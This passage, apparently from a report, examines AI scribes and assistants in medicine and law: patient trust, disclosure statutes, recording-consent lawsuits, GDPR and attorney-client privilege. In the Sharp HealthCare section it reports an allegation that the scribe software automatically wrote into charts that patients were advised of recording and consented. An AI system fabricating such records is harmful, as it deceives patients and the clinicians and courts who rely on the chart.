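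An advertisement is a poor substitute for a conversation with one's own doctor, because people may wonder why a doctor would advertise AI at all, and they have no past experience with that doctor to draw on.

How a doctor uses AI also affects trust. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions, AI only highlighted features in images of the eye. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before deciding.

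In the first experiment, which had 489 participants, trust in the decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Participants were also more likely to feel that an AI that suggested a diagnosis would neglect what was unique about them. But their willingness to follow the advice was 5.62 with highlighting and 5.42 with a suggested diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance.

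A second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor formed an opinion first and checked the AI afterwards. In written comments, participants worried that wrong AI output would bias the doctor.

Research outside medicine has found similar effects. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less, mainly because others saw their work as less legitimate. The effect was smaller among people who already liked AI. The paper also describes a study in which readers trusted a text's quality just as much after learning that its writer had used AI, but thought the writer less qualified and less hard-working. A patient could therefore think less of a doctor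 who uses AI, even if the patient is satisfied with the advice.

The effect on satisfaction may depend more on whether people believe AI was involved than on the messages they receive. *Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of crisis counselling, reports that reviewers who don't know how messages were written find AI-assisted ones more human and empathetic than purely human ones. Yet people rate messages lower when they suspect AI, even if none was used.

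### What if honesty lowers trust?

Some doctors would rather not tell patients that AI helped with a decision. One participant in *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of physicians' views on AI tools, felt that telling them might "advertise [that] I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of". The physician was also concerned for patients, since all the physicians in the study thought that losing a patient's trust could harm the patient's health.

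Loss of trust is a serious concern, but a weaker reason for secrecy than it looks. If a patient trusts her doctor partly because she thinks the doctor worked everything out alone, her trust rests on a mistake. Losing that trust matters most if it leads her to reject good advice or avoid care. The German experiments found no reliable sign that people would follow advice less, while the American one found that they would be less keen to book an appointment, but none of these experiments observed what real patients do.

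Secrecy also lasts only until somebody notices the screen or asks directly. In the crisis counselling study, counsellors who acknowledged clients' suspicions about AI and reassured them had markedly better outcomes than those who avoided the subject. More skilful counsellors may have been more likely to respond openly, so openness may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding gives doctors little reason to think evasion would work better.

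The trust experiments also bear on whether AI use is material. If hearing about it changes people's minds about booking an appointment, they evidently attach significance to it, though people can also be swayed by things that shouldn't affect a medical decision, such as a doctor's accent. Reis and colleagues found no significant difference between administrative and medical uses of AI, which suggests that many participants were reacting to AI in general. That reaction supports a general notice more than a report of each suggestion.

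Doctors can reduce the loss of trust by explaining how they used the software. A doctor who can truthfully say "I looked at your knee first, and then checked my thinking against the computer" would probably reassure many patients. It may reassure them too much, because forming an opinion first doesn't reliably protect doctors from wrong advice, and nobody has shown that this routine improves decisions.

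If each doctor decides what to disclose, those most worried about their image will probably disclose least. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on AI in health communication, argues that disclosure should be "policy, not etiquette". It also calls for research on how disclosure changes trust over time. A patient might distrust the first doctor who mentions an assistant but no longer mind hearing about one by her fifth visit.

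### Disclosure laws in California and Texas

The California Legislature's *California § 1339.75* (2024), often known as AB 3030, requires a clinic that uses generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about their health to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter or email, and at the start and end of an audio message. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills, or messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

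If the knee visit took place in Sacramento, the rule wouldn't apply to a suggestion that only the doctor could see, because it isn't a communication to the patient. If the doctor then recommended paracetamol, the advice would be the doctor's own. A take-home summary that the assistant drafted for the patient would need a disclaimer if the clinic sent it automatically, but not if the doctor had reviewed it. The law sets no standard for the review, so a quick skim might be enough.

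Other California law doesn't fill the gap in disclosure rules. The state's Medical Practice Act doesn't specifically require doctors to tell patients that they use AI, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The analysis examines AB 1979, a bill whose July 2026 version would require clinics to take reasonable steps to protect professionals' independent judgement when software informs their care. The bill's definition of decision support would cover live suggestions. But it mainly protects the doctor's freedom to disagree with the software, and the board's summary mentions no duty to tell the patient about a disagreement.

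Texas's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, goes further. It allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's medical record, but they must tell their patients and review all records created with AI. The duty to tell patients depends on how the practitioner uses the software, so it applies even when the patient never sees the AI's advice.

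The law gives recommendations based on the medical record as just one example of diagnostic use, so a vendor's argument that live suggestions are exempt because they come from the conversation seems weak. An AI scribe that only drafts notes probably falls outside the duty to tell patients. A practitioner can face a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one.

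Another Texas law took effect in January 2026, but its scope is less clear. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), enacted through HB 149, requires a provider to make a disclosure if AI "is used in relation to health care service or treatment". Read literally, that covers hidden advice and probably AI scribes. But the provider must disclose that the patient "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system", which hardly describes a patient whose doctor reads a prompt on a screen. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* takes the narrower view that the law concerns patients who interact with AI.

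The provider must make this disclosure by the date of the first treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only after giving the provider 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties then start at $10,000, or $80,000 for a violation that can't be fixed.

Neither Texas law requires the doctor to reveal what the software suggested. As the medical association points out, S.B. 1188 doesn't specify how to disclose AI use, so a line in the registration papers might satisfy it. A patient in Houston could therefore know that her doctor uses AI for diagnosis but not that it recommended testing her knee for infection. Whether the doctor should tell her depends on the ordinary law of informed consent.

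### What should the clinic keep?

A patient who later asks what the assistant suggested can get a reliable answer only if someone kept a record of the suggestions. A useful log would contain the wording of each suggestion, when it appeared, whether the practitioner opened it, what they did next, and the software's version and settings at the time.

After the baby's death at Penda, investigators couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the red alerts. A log of what appeared on the screen could have helped them distinguish a software fault from a clinician's decision. Patients and their families couldn't have told them, because AI Consult's messages go only to the clinician.

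Logs also carry risks for practitioners. After a patient comes to harm, the one correct alert that a doctor dismissed will stand out, and people may overlook the dozens of false alarms around it. A doctor who expects to defend every dismissal in court could start ordering tests just to be safe. It would limit that pressure to ask for a brief reason only when the doctor overrules a serious warning, and the reason could later help both the doctor and the patient. Routine prompts could stay in the log without comment.

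Marks in the note can show which text the AI drafted and which the practitioner wrote or changed. They would help a later doctor or the patient decide what to check for mistakes. A single "AI-assisted" label on every note would be much less useful, since some doctors rewrite most of a draft and others barely change it.

Even detailed marks show only who produced the words. If the doctor says aloud that the knee is probably arthritic and the assistant writes that down, the text would be marked as the software's even though the doctor made the judgement. If the doctor reads "osteoarthritis" on the screen and types it in by hand, the software's suggestion would be marked as the doctor's. A clinic that wants to know where a diagnosis came from needs the log as well as the marks.

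### A patient asks for the recording

In August 2026, a judge in Clark County, Washington, ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that a patient had no right to the audio an AI scribe had recorded during her appointment. The American Medical Association calls the decision one of the first of its kind in the country. The dispute began with a telehealth visit in March, the patient's last with her primary care doctor, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*

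The judge reasoned that the audio served administrative purposes and compared it to a doctor's handwritten notes. On this view, the recording is raw material for the official record, which the patient can read, much as a doctor might jot down a few words during a visit and throw the paper away after writing it up. Requiring clinics to hand over recordings would also create practical problems. They would have to store the recordings securely and might have to remove the voices of relatives who hadn't agreed to share what they said. Some clinics would probably respond by deleting all audio immediately, leaving none for patients or safety audits.

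A patient can reply that handwritten notes are a poor comparison because they contain only what the doctor chose to write down, while a recording contains what both people said. If the signed note leaves out her stomach trouble, the doctor's jottings may leave it out too, but the audio would show whether she mentioned it. Much of the recording is also her own words about her own body. And for as long as the clinic keeps the file, it can check its account against the audio, while she has to rely on memory.

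The patient's argument seems stronger on fairness, and the clinic's seems stronger on the burden of storing recordings. A narrower rule could meet both concerns by letting a patient who disputes the note hear any recording that still exists, without requiring clinics to keep every file.

The judge's reasoning also fits an AI scribe better than an assistant that gives live suggestions. Federal privacy rules generally give American patients access to records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. A clinic can say that it used a scribe's audio only to write the note. It would be harder to deny that the audio informed a decision if an assistant had used it to make a recommendation that changed the prescription, and harder still to deny this about a log of the recommendations. The Washington decision came from a county trial court, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree, and Law360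 suggests that more such disputes could follow.

Patients who want the audio can try to make their own recording. Few do so yet, and apps for this often have only a few thousand downloads, according to an article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Some providers expect the practice to grow as patients get used to their doctors' scribes, although some hospitals might forbid it. A hospital that records its patients would find it hard to defend forbidding them to record, especially if it also refuses to share its own audio.

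## Who must agree to being recorded?

US federal law and most states require only one person in a conversation to consent to recording, so the doctor's consent may be enough. California, Pennsylvania and several other states require everyone's consent. Patients have sued hospitals under both kinds of law, but the cases are at an early stage and the main legal questions are still open.

### One-party and all-party consent

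Under one-party consent, anyone taking part in a conversation may record it or let someone else record it. The federal Wiretap Act follows this rule, but one person's consent doesn't count if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, as privacy lawyers Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*.

In a one-party state, the doctor in the knee visit could start the app without asking the patient or her son. Other rules may still require the doctor to tell the patient about the app. Texas, for example, is a one-party state, but doctors there must tell patients about AI they use for diagnosis.

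Some states require all-party consent, which means that everyone in a private conversation must agree before anyone records it. *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, puts the number of these states at 11. Other counts differ, partly because some states have separate rules for phone calls and in-person conversations.

California's rule covers confidential conversations, meaning those a participant could reasonably expect to stay between the people involved. A medical visit almost certainly qualifies. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed in April against the health systems Sutter Health and MemorialCare, cites damages of $5,000 per violation or three times the actual harm, whichever is greater. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the damages can multiply with each visit.

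Hospitals often answer questions about recording by saying their software complies with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA generally doesn't require a hospital to ask each patient before sharing their information with a contractor that helps write its records. But it doesn't override stricter state privacy laws, so Alston & Bird warns that complying with it is not a complete defence.

### Is the vendor a tool or a listener?

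Courts have long held that people can't eavesdrop on their own conversations, and that a tape recorder is only an extension of the person using it. But a human helper can count as an eavesdropper. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the California Supreme Court let a man sue someone who had secretly listened to his call on an extension phone at the request of the woman he was talking to.

An AI scribe records a conversation as a tape recorder does, but the audio goes to a company that may have its own uses for it. California judges have used two tests to decide whether such a company is a tool or a separate listener. Under the extension test, the company is a tool unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the capability test, being able to do so is enough to make it a separate listener.

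Suppose the knee visit takes place in California and the doctor forgets to ask for consent. The vendor's position would depend on its contract with the clinic:

| What the vendor can do with the audio | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Write the note, with no right or technical means to do anything else | Tool | Tool |
| Write the note and train its models, but it has never done the training | Probably a tool | Separate listener |
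| Write the note and train its models, and it does both | Separate listener | Separate listener |

The tests give different results only for a vendor that has the right to train on recordings but hasn't done so. The capability test suits patients better in this case, because they can't see what happens on the vendor's servers and the vendor could start training next year. The objection is that almost any company that handles audio could misuse it, so if technical ability alone were enough, every online service would count as a listener and a clinic would gain nothing by negotiating a stricter contract.

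The leading examples come from customer service. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in August 2025 in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case about software that takes phone orders for Domino's. The customer alleged that ConverseNow used callers' data to improve its own services. The judge considered this reason enough not to treat the company as a mere extension of Domino's, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025).

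Six months earlier, another federal judge in California had let a similar case against Google over its call centre software go ahead. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the judge rejected Google's argument that it hadn't trained its model on the data. A vendor's assurance that it doesn't train on recordings may therefore not end a case early. Both judges were deciding only whether the cases could continue, so they had to assume that the customers' allegations were true.

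A vendor's privacy policy can be used as evidence against it. Bleicher and Landis describe a lawsuit against SoundHound, whose voice software answered a customer's call to a Chipotle restaurant. The customer argues that SoundHound was listening for its own purposes, and quotes the company's statements about using conversational data to improve its services.

These tests mostly determine whether the vendor is liable for wiretapping. Another section of the California law forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and it applies to the clinic even if the vendor is only a tool. A clinic therefore needs its patients' consent even if it bans its vendor from training on the recordings. The Sutter complaint relies on that section and names the health systems as defendants, but not Abridge, whose scribe they used.

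### Three lawsuits over Abridge

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego County Superior Court in late November 2025, alleging that a Sharp clinic used Abridge to record his July appointment without telling him (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). He says that he found out only by reading his notes, and that the clinic apologised and told him the recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

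The complaint also alleges that Abridge automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented". If so, the software fabricated the line that a hospital would use to prove consent. A template that inserts the sentence by default could do this without anyone intending to deceive, but a doctor who signed the note would still have confirmed a conversation that never took place.

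Saucedo estimates in his complaint that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At $5,000 each for a single visit, that would come to $500 million, although a court would first have to let him sue on behalf of them all. He also wants the court to stop Sharp from using the tool without proper consent, and wants his records amended, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Sharp declined to comment. The case was still open in April 2026, when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered the Sutter lawsuit.

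*Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported on November 5 on the newer Pennsylvania case, a recent class action in Pittsburgh alleging that health care providers' use of AI breaks the state's wiretapping law. The case, listed among state court cases, concerns Abridge, Allegheny Health Network and its parent company, Highmark Health. The defendants don't appear to have replied publicly, and no ruling has been reported.

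Highmark also owns a health insurer, and its agreement with Abridge includes plans to use AI to get the insurer's approval for treatment while the patient and doctor are still talking (Abridge, 2025). This could spare patients weeks of waiting. But someone who agrees to let software take notes may not expect it to start a request to their insurer, so the doctor should mention this when asking for consent. Abridge's announcement doesn't establish that the insurer receives any audio.

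The third lawsuit, in federal court, is against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A mother identified as Jane Doe alleges that the hospital recorded her children's visits with Abridge without meaningful consent (WHIO, *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool*, November 27, 2026). *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) adds that the children's care included mental health services and that Abridge allegedly used recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says its tools are secure and comply with HIPAA.

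Ohio requires only one party's consent to a recording, so the mother probably can't win on recording law just by showing that nobody asked her. She could invoke the federal exception by arguing that the hospital made the recordings to disclose private medical information unlawfully, but the hospital could reply that it made them to write notes. Medical confidentiality claims may suit her better because they concern who received the children's information rather than who agreed to the recording.

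She may also have to prove that the software was running. The complaint alleges that all of the hospital's clinics had adopted Abridge by May 2025, but local news reported at the time that about a quarter of providers used it. This kind of detail can decide a case in federal court, where people must show that something concrete happened to them. In July 2026, a federal judge dismissed a case over Google's Gemini because the users hadn't identified any personal information that the AI had accessed, according to Bleicher and Landis. The users have since amended their complaint.

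### Relatives, interpreters and people who never spoke

In a one-party state, the doctor's consent covers everyone on the recording. In an all-party state, everyone who takes part in the conversation has to agree, including the son in the knee visit and any parent or partner who joins in. The doctor can easily ask the whole room at once, but has to remember to ask again if someone arrives late. If the son objects, his mother should decide whether he steps out or the app stays off.

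An interpreter speaks for much of the visit, so a careful clinic would treat them as a party and get their consent too. The clinic can arrange this in advance through the interpreting agency. If the interpreter joins by phone, another state's law may also apply. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the state's all-party rule to an office in Georgia that had recorded calls with Californians. The patient's consent also depends on the interpreter, who has to translate the request accurately before the recording starts.

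Parents usually consent on behalf of young children. That works less well for teenagers, who in many states can get some care, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections, without a parent's permission. A doctor who wants to record a conversation about such care should ask the teenager in private. Younger children can't give legal consent, but a seven-year-old can understand "this phone is listening so that I can remember what you tell me", and can say no. Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that Rady Children's hospital in San Diego requires consent.

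A nurse who comes in and talks to the patient also becomes part of the conversation. The hospital can get its staff's agreement before it introduces the assistant, but few nurses would feel able to refuse their employer. Limiting managers' access to the recordings would protect nurses better than a signed consent form.

An assistant's microphone may pick up people its user didn't expect to record, such as a patient behind the next curtain in an emergency department, so the user can't ask their permission first. California's law applies to intentional recording, so one accidental capture probably doesn't break it. But the state's courts count a recording as intentional if the person making it was substantially certain it would capture a confidential conversation. A hospital that gives staff badge microphones in a crowded ward and then finds other patients' voices in the transcripts could no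 longer call such recordings accidental. It would do better to use short-range microphones, switch them off between patients, and delete stray speech before the software drafts anything.

Someone who is only mentioned in a conversation isn't a party to it, so recording laws don't require their consent. Suppose the knee patient mentions that her sister has bipolar disorder. Asking the sister would be impractical, and it would reveal to her that the patient is seeing a doctor. Doctors have always written down family histories without asking the family, but now a company may hold the sister's name and the whole story in the patient's own words. The doctor needs only "sister: bipolar disorder" in the note. Leaving out her name, deleting the audio and banning other uses of it would protect her in ways that consent can't.

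### How European law differs

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations do with personal information, whether or not they record anyone. A hospital needs a legal basis to use health data, but consent is only one of several. The hospital can often rely instead on the need to provide care. It must then tell the patient about the assistant, but doesn't need her consent under the GDPR. Consent can be a weak basis, because the regulation requires it to be freely given, and its preamble warns against relying on it where one side has much more power than the other.

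The regulation makes a similar distinction between tools and listeners. A vendor that handles audio only on the hospital's instructions is a "processor". If it decides to train its own models on the audio, it becomes a "controller" for that purpose and needs a separate legal basis, because the hospital's basis for writing a medical note wouldn't automatically cover the training.

The knee patient's sister has more protection in Europe, because the information is about her even though she wasn't there. In principle, an organisation that obtains someone's data from another person has to inform the person the data is about. There are exceptions for professional secrecy and disproportionate effort, so the hospital probably wouldn't have to contact her. But it would still have to limit what it collects about her and how long it keeps the data.

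European countries can also have stricter rules on recording. Germany's criminal code makes it an offence to record someone's private speech without authority, so a German doctor would normally have to ask everyone in the room anyway. The GDPR does more than California's recording law to control what happens to the audio later, and it covers people who never spoke. California's law lets anyone in the conversation refuse to be recorded, and claim a fixed sum if the clinic records them without their consent.

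### Is the consent informed?

A clinic can get a patient's signature without her understanding what she has agreed to, for example by placing the request for consent in the middle of a long registration form. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in *The Mercury News* (2026) that clinics should ask for consent to recording separately and more often than once every ten years, and that patients should be able to withdraw it.

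A notice that mentions only recording may not be enough. The customer suing SoundHound heard that her call "will be recorded", but argues that this didn't tell her another company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes. Patients could make the same argument about a sign that says only that the clinic records visits.

Patients can become less willing to consent to recording when they learn more about it. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Katharine Lawrence and colleagues asked 103 patients about consenting to AI scribes. About 82% were willing after a basic explanation, but only about 55% were willing after a full explanation of the AI's features, how it stored data and which companies were involved. If everyone who was willing after the full explanation was also willing after the basic one, about a third of those who first agreed would have changed their minds.

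The study was small, and what people say in a survey may not match what they do in a clinic. A long technical explanation could also alarm people even if no single fact in it bothers them. Still, the drop makes the low refusal rates in the UCLA and Wisconsin trials harder to interpret, because patients may have been comfortable with the scribe or may not have known much about it.

*Patient perspective on AI scribes* (Baum, 2026) cites research in which 57% of patients preferred to be told about the AI scribe face to face, while 45% accepted an email. A clinic could do both by emailing the details to patients who want them and asking a short question in the room.

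The doctor has to describe the recording accurately. Baum, a physician, suggests telling patients that the tool "only records medical details we discuss". That might describe the finished note, but not the recording. A patient who believed the script might talk freely about her marriage, thinking it wasn't being recorded.

A better script could be nearly as short: "An outside company will record everything we say and draft my notes. It deletes the recording after 30 days and can't use it for anything else. If you'd rather not, I'll type." The doctor could say this only if the contract made it true, so the clinic could use the script to check its contract.

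Some software makes informed consent harder because other people in a meeting can't see that it is running. Bleicher and Landis describe a lawsuit against Granola, a notetaker that captures audio directly from the user's computer and doesn't appear as a participant in video meetings. The complaint alleges that the company advertises this invisibility and that, on some plans, it uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Other people in the meeting may have no account and so no way to opt out. A client in a video consultation would be in that position, and would depend entirely on the practitioner to tell them about the software.

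### Is it free?

The knee patient is in pain and wants the doctor to like her. If the doctor is already about to start the app, refusing may feel like making trouble. Patients may also fear worse care, and some well-meant scripts encourage that fear. Baum also suggests saying that the scribe lets the doctor "focus fully on you", which implies that a patient who refuses will get only part of the doctor's attention.

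That may be true, since doctors in the Singapore study made more eye contact when they used a scribe. The doctor can't promise that nothing will change, but can promise the same treatment and as much time as the visit needs. Baum says that people from different cultures, disadvantaged groups and those with limited literacy are more likely to decline. If so, a clinic that rushes visits with patients who refuse would mostly penalise people who already have trouble getting good care.

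Free consent also includes being able to stop the recording. Suppose a patient agrees to be recorded, then starts to talk about her drinking and asks the doctor to turn the app off. Nothing she says next is recorded, but the app already has her first sentence about drinking and may put it in the note. The doctor should ask whether she wants that part removed. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawing it doesn't make earlier use of the recording unlawful. If the vendor has already trained a model on her words, it can delete the file but can't easily remove what the model learned from it.

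### Which safeguards help most?

Asking for consent aloud takes little effort and gives people a chance to ask questions. In an all-party state, the doctor has to ask before starting the app, because recording the question would mean recording someone who hasn't agreed yet. The doctor can then start the app and ask everyone to confirm their answer, so that the recording includes proof of consent. EMARKETER notes that Abridge's website offers scripts for asking permission, so in the case of the patients suing over its scribe, the vendor may have supplied a script that nobody used. If the allegations against Sharp are true, hospitals shouldn't accept a line in the note as proof of consent. The software could leave the consent field blank until the doctor fills it in.

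A visible pause control, such as a desk button with a light that shows when the microphone is on, would help with interruptions and changes of mind. The patient should be able to reach it, because asking the doctor to stop draws attention to whatever she is about to say. Pausing leaves a gap in the draft, which the doctor has to fill from memory. The note shouldn't mark where the pauses were, because a marked gap can reveal that she had something to hide.

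Deleting the audio immediately is the best protection against a security breach, but it also destroys the best evidence of what people said. Keeping the audio for a few weeks after the patient can read the note would be a reasonable compromise if she can ask for earlier deletion and the clinic has to preserve the recording once she disputes the note. The limit should cover the transcript and any copies, since deleting the recording does little to protect privacy if the vendor keeps a full transcript.

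A ban on training does more than the other safeguards to keep the vendor in the role of a tool. But a clause that forbids training only on "identifiable" recordings may still let the vendor remove names from the transcripts and train on the rest. A patient's story can identify her even without her name. Voices are harder to disguise, and HIPAA's standard list of identifiers includes voice prints.

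The ban also has a drawback for patients. Speech recognition has worked worst for people whose voices were rare in the training data, and it will improve slowly for them if nobody may use recordings of them. Vendors could ask patients for separate permission to train on their recordings, perhaps after the visit and in exchange for payment, and hide the answer from the doctor so that patients needn't worry that refusing would affect their care.

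## What changes when the client is talking to a lawyer?

An opponent in a lawsuit normally can't find out what a client told their lawyer, but that protection may fail if an AI vendor also hears the conversation. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York let prosecutors read a defendant's chats with a public chatbot. The ruling doesn't settle whether an opponent could get a transcript made by a lawyer's own listening assistant, which probably depends heavily on the vendor's contract.

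### Privilege and confidentiality

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality is a professional rule against revealing information about a client's case, wherever it came from. A judge can still order the lawyer to hand over that information unless it is also protected by attorney-client privilege, a rule of evidence that covers much less. In American law, privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that were made for the purpose of legal advice, were meant to be confidential, and were kept confidential. If a neighbour tells the lawyer that the client was drunk on the night of an accident, the lawyer must keep that confidential, but it isn't privileged, because the neighbour isn't the client.

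Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), privilege lets clients refuse to reveal what they told their lawyer about an event, but it doesn't let them refuse to answer questions about the event itself.

An outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege by being in the room. If a client brings a friend for moral support, courts usually treat the conversation as not confidential, and the opponent can ask about it. Telling an outsider about the conversation afterwards can have the same effect. Courts make exceptions for people who help the lawyer advise the client, such as paralegals and interpreters. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that the privilege could cover a client's conversations with an accountant who worked for the law firm.

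A separate protection, called work product, covers what lawyers and their helpers prepare for a lawsuit. It is harder to lose by sharing than attorney-client privilege is, but an opponent who badly needs the facts in a document and can't get them elsewhere can sometimes obtain it.

### Is the vendor an outsider?

The defendant in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) was an executive charged with defrauding investors. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected them.

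The chats weren't communications with a lawyer, because Claude isn't one. They weren't confidential, because the privacy policy allowed Anthropic to train on users' chats and to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found it harder to decide whether the defendant had used Claude to get legal advice, but concluded that he hadn't, because his lawyers hadn't told him to use it and Claude disclaims giving such advice. The work product claim failed because the defendant had prepared the documents on his own and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy.

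Most of this reasoning doesn't fit a lawyer who uses a listening assistant in a client interview:

| What privilege requires | The defendant's chats with Claude | A client interview with the lawyer's assistant running |
|---|---|---|
| Client and lawyer are communicating | No | Yes |
| The communication is confidential | No, given the privacy policy | Depends on the vendor's terms and practices |
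| The purpose is legal advice | No, because he acted on his own | Yes |

The remaining concern for lawyers is confidentiality. Rakoff wrote in a footnote to the ruling that even if some of what the defendant typed into Claude was privileged, the defendant gave up the privilege by sharing it, as he would have by telling any other third party. A transcript of a client interview is almost entirely privileged. If the vendor has similar rights over the audio, an opponent could argue that the lawyer gave up the privilege by sending it to the vendor.

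The lawyer could reply that the vendor is more like a typist. Lawyers already use outside companies to send privileged emails and store files, and this doesn't normally destroy the privilege. Rakoff rejected a comparison between Claude and ordinary cloud software, partly because using such software doesn't make a document privileged. But a client interview is already privileged, so the lawyer only has to show that the software didn't destroy the privilege.

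What the software does may matter too. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's result by treating the chatbot as a conversation partner. That description hardly fits an AI scribe that only transcribes, but it is a better fit for an assistant that gives live suggestions.

Commentators disagree about how far Rakoff's ruling reaches. Syracuse, Goldrich and colleagues write in *Talking to AI Could Talk You Out of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) that the company's permission to listen in was enough to destroy the privilege. That seems too broad, because Rakoff also relied on the company's rights to train on the chats and disclose them. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), he left open what happens when lawyers use AI themselves, when the tool isn't public, or when the privacy policy is different. However, Bloomberg Government's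 *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some business services that let nonlawyers ask legal questions, so paying for a subscription may not be enough to protect the privilege.

Rakoff also suggested that if the lawyers had told the defendant to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, much like the accountant in *Kovel*. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats this as an invitation to lawyers to direct their clients' use of AI. Such a tentative suggestion is a weak basis for a firm's policy, but it does favour a tool that the lawyer chooses and controls.

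In the same month, a federal court in Michigan protected a litigant's AI materials in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case. The litigant had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare. As Syracuse and colleagues explain, the court held that sharing work product gives up its protection only if the material goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one. The two results can be reconciled because a person without a lawyer does their own legal work, whereas the defendant in New York had lawyers who hadn't asked for his reports.

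In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California ruled that prompts the plaintiffs' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT were also protected, as work product, because they revealed the lawyers' thinking. None of these three trial court rulings involved a recording of a client interview, and none binds other judges.

### What bar associations advise

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the starting point for American lawyers, applies their existing duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, a lawyer must get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a "self-learning" tool, one that learns from what its users enter. A standard clause in the engagement letter, the agreement a client signs when hiring a lawyer, isn't enough. The reason, quoted in Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, is that such a tool could improperly reveal one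 client's information even if only lawyers at the same firm use it. For example, a colleague working for a client's business rival might receive a draft that draws on the client's interview.

According to the summary in Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*, the New York City Bar Association concluded in December 2025 that a lawyer needs the client's consent before AI records their conversation, even if the lawyer keeps only a summary that looks like an ordinary note. The association reasoned that people speak differently when they know someone is making a verbatim record. Its consent rule is stricter than New York's recording law, which requires only one party's consent.

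The lawyer must also check the AI's transcript or summary before relying on it, preferably while the conversation is still fresh in memory. Deciding how long to keep the recording is harder, because it could later prove what the lawyer advised but could also expose remarks that neither person had thought through. The association advises firms to set a retention policy, tell clients about it and follow it.

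Clients can bring their own notetakers, and the ban on secret recording applies only to lawyers. Lawyers can ask clients not to record, or warn them that the recording may not stay privileged. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1270* examines engagement letters that forbid clients to record. Syracuse and colleagues explain that these letters are acceptable if they don't mislead clients about when the lawyer may drop them, or make clients agree in advance to being dropped. 2Civility suggests that if a client insists on an unvetted tool and the lawyer can't make it safe, the lawyer should consider whether to continue. Stopping would be harsh on a client who is deaf or speaks another language, since 2Civility also notes that transcripts help such clients follow their cases. The firm could offer them a transcript from a tool it has checked.

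Later guidance covers more situations. Under the New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026), lawyers may use AI to record people who aren't clients, with permission, but the association warns that lawyers often have reasons not to, as Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls* reports. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, include separate guidelines on recording conversations and on AI systems that act for lawyers.

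A tool that runs entirely on the lawyer's device would avoid the problem of the outside vendor. CBA National's *Using AI to summarize client meetings* recommends this option to lawyers in British Columbia, who would still need informed consent. However, one recorder it describes stores audio on the device but may still upload it for transcription.

These opinions tell lawyers how to meet their professional duties. They don't bind a judge who has to decide whether a transcript is privileged.

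### A client corrects a date

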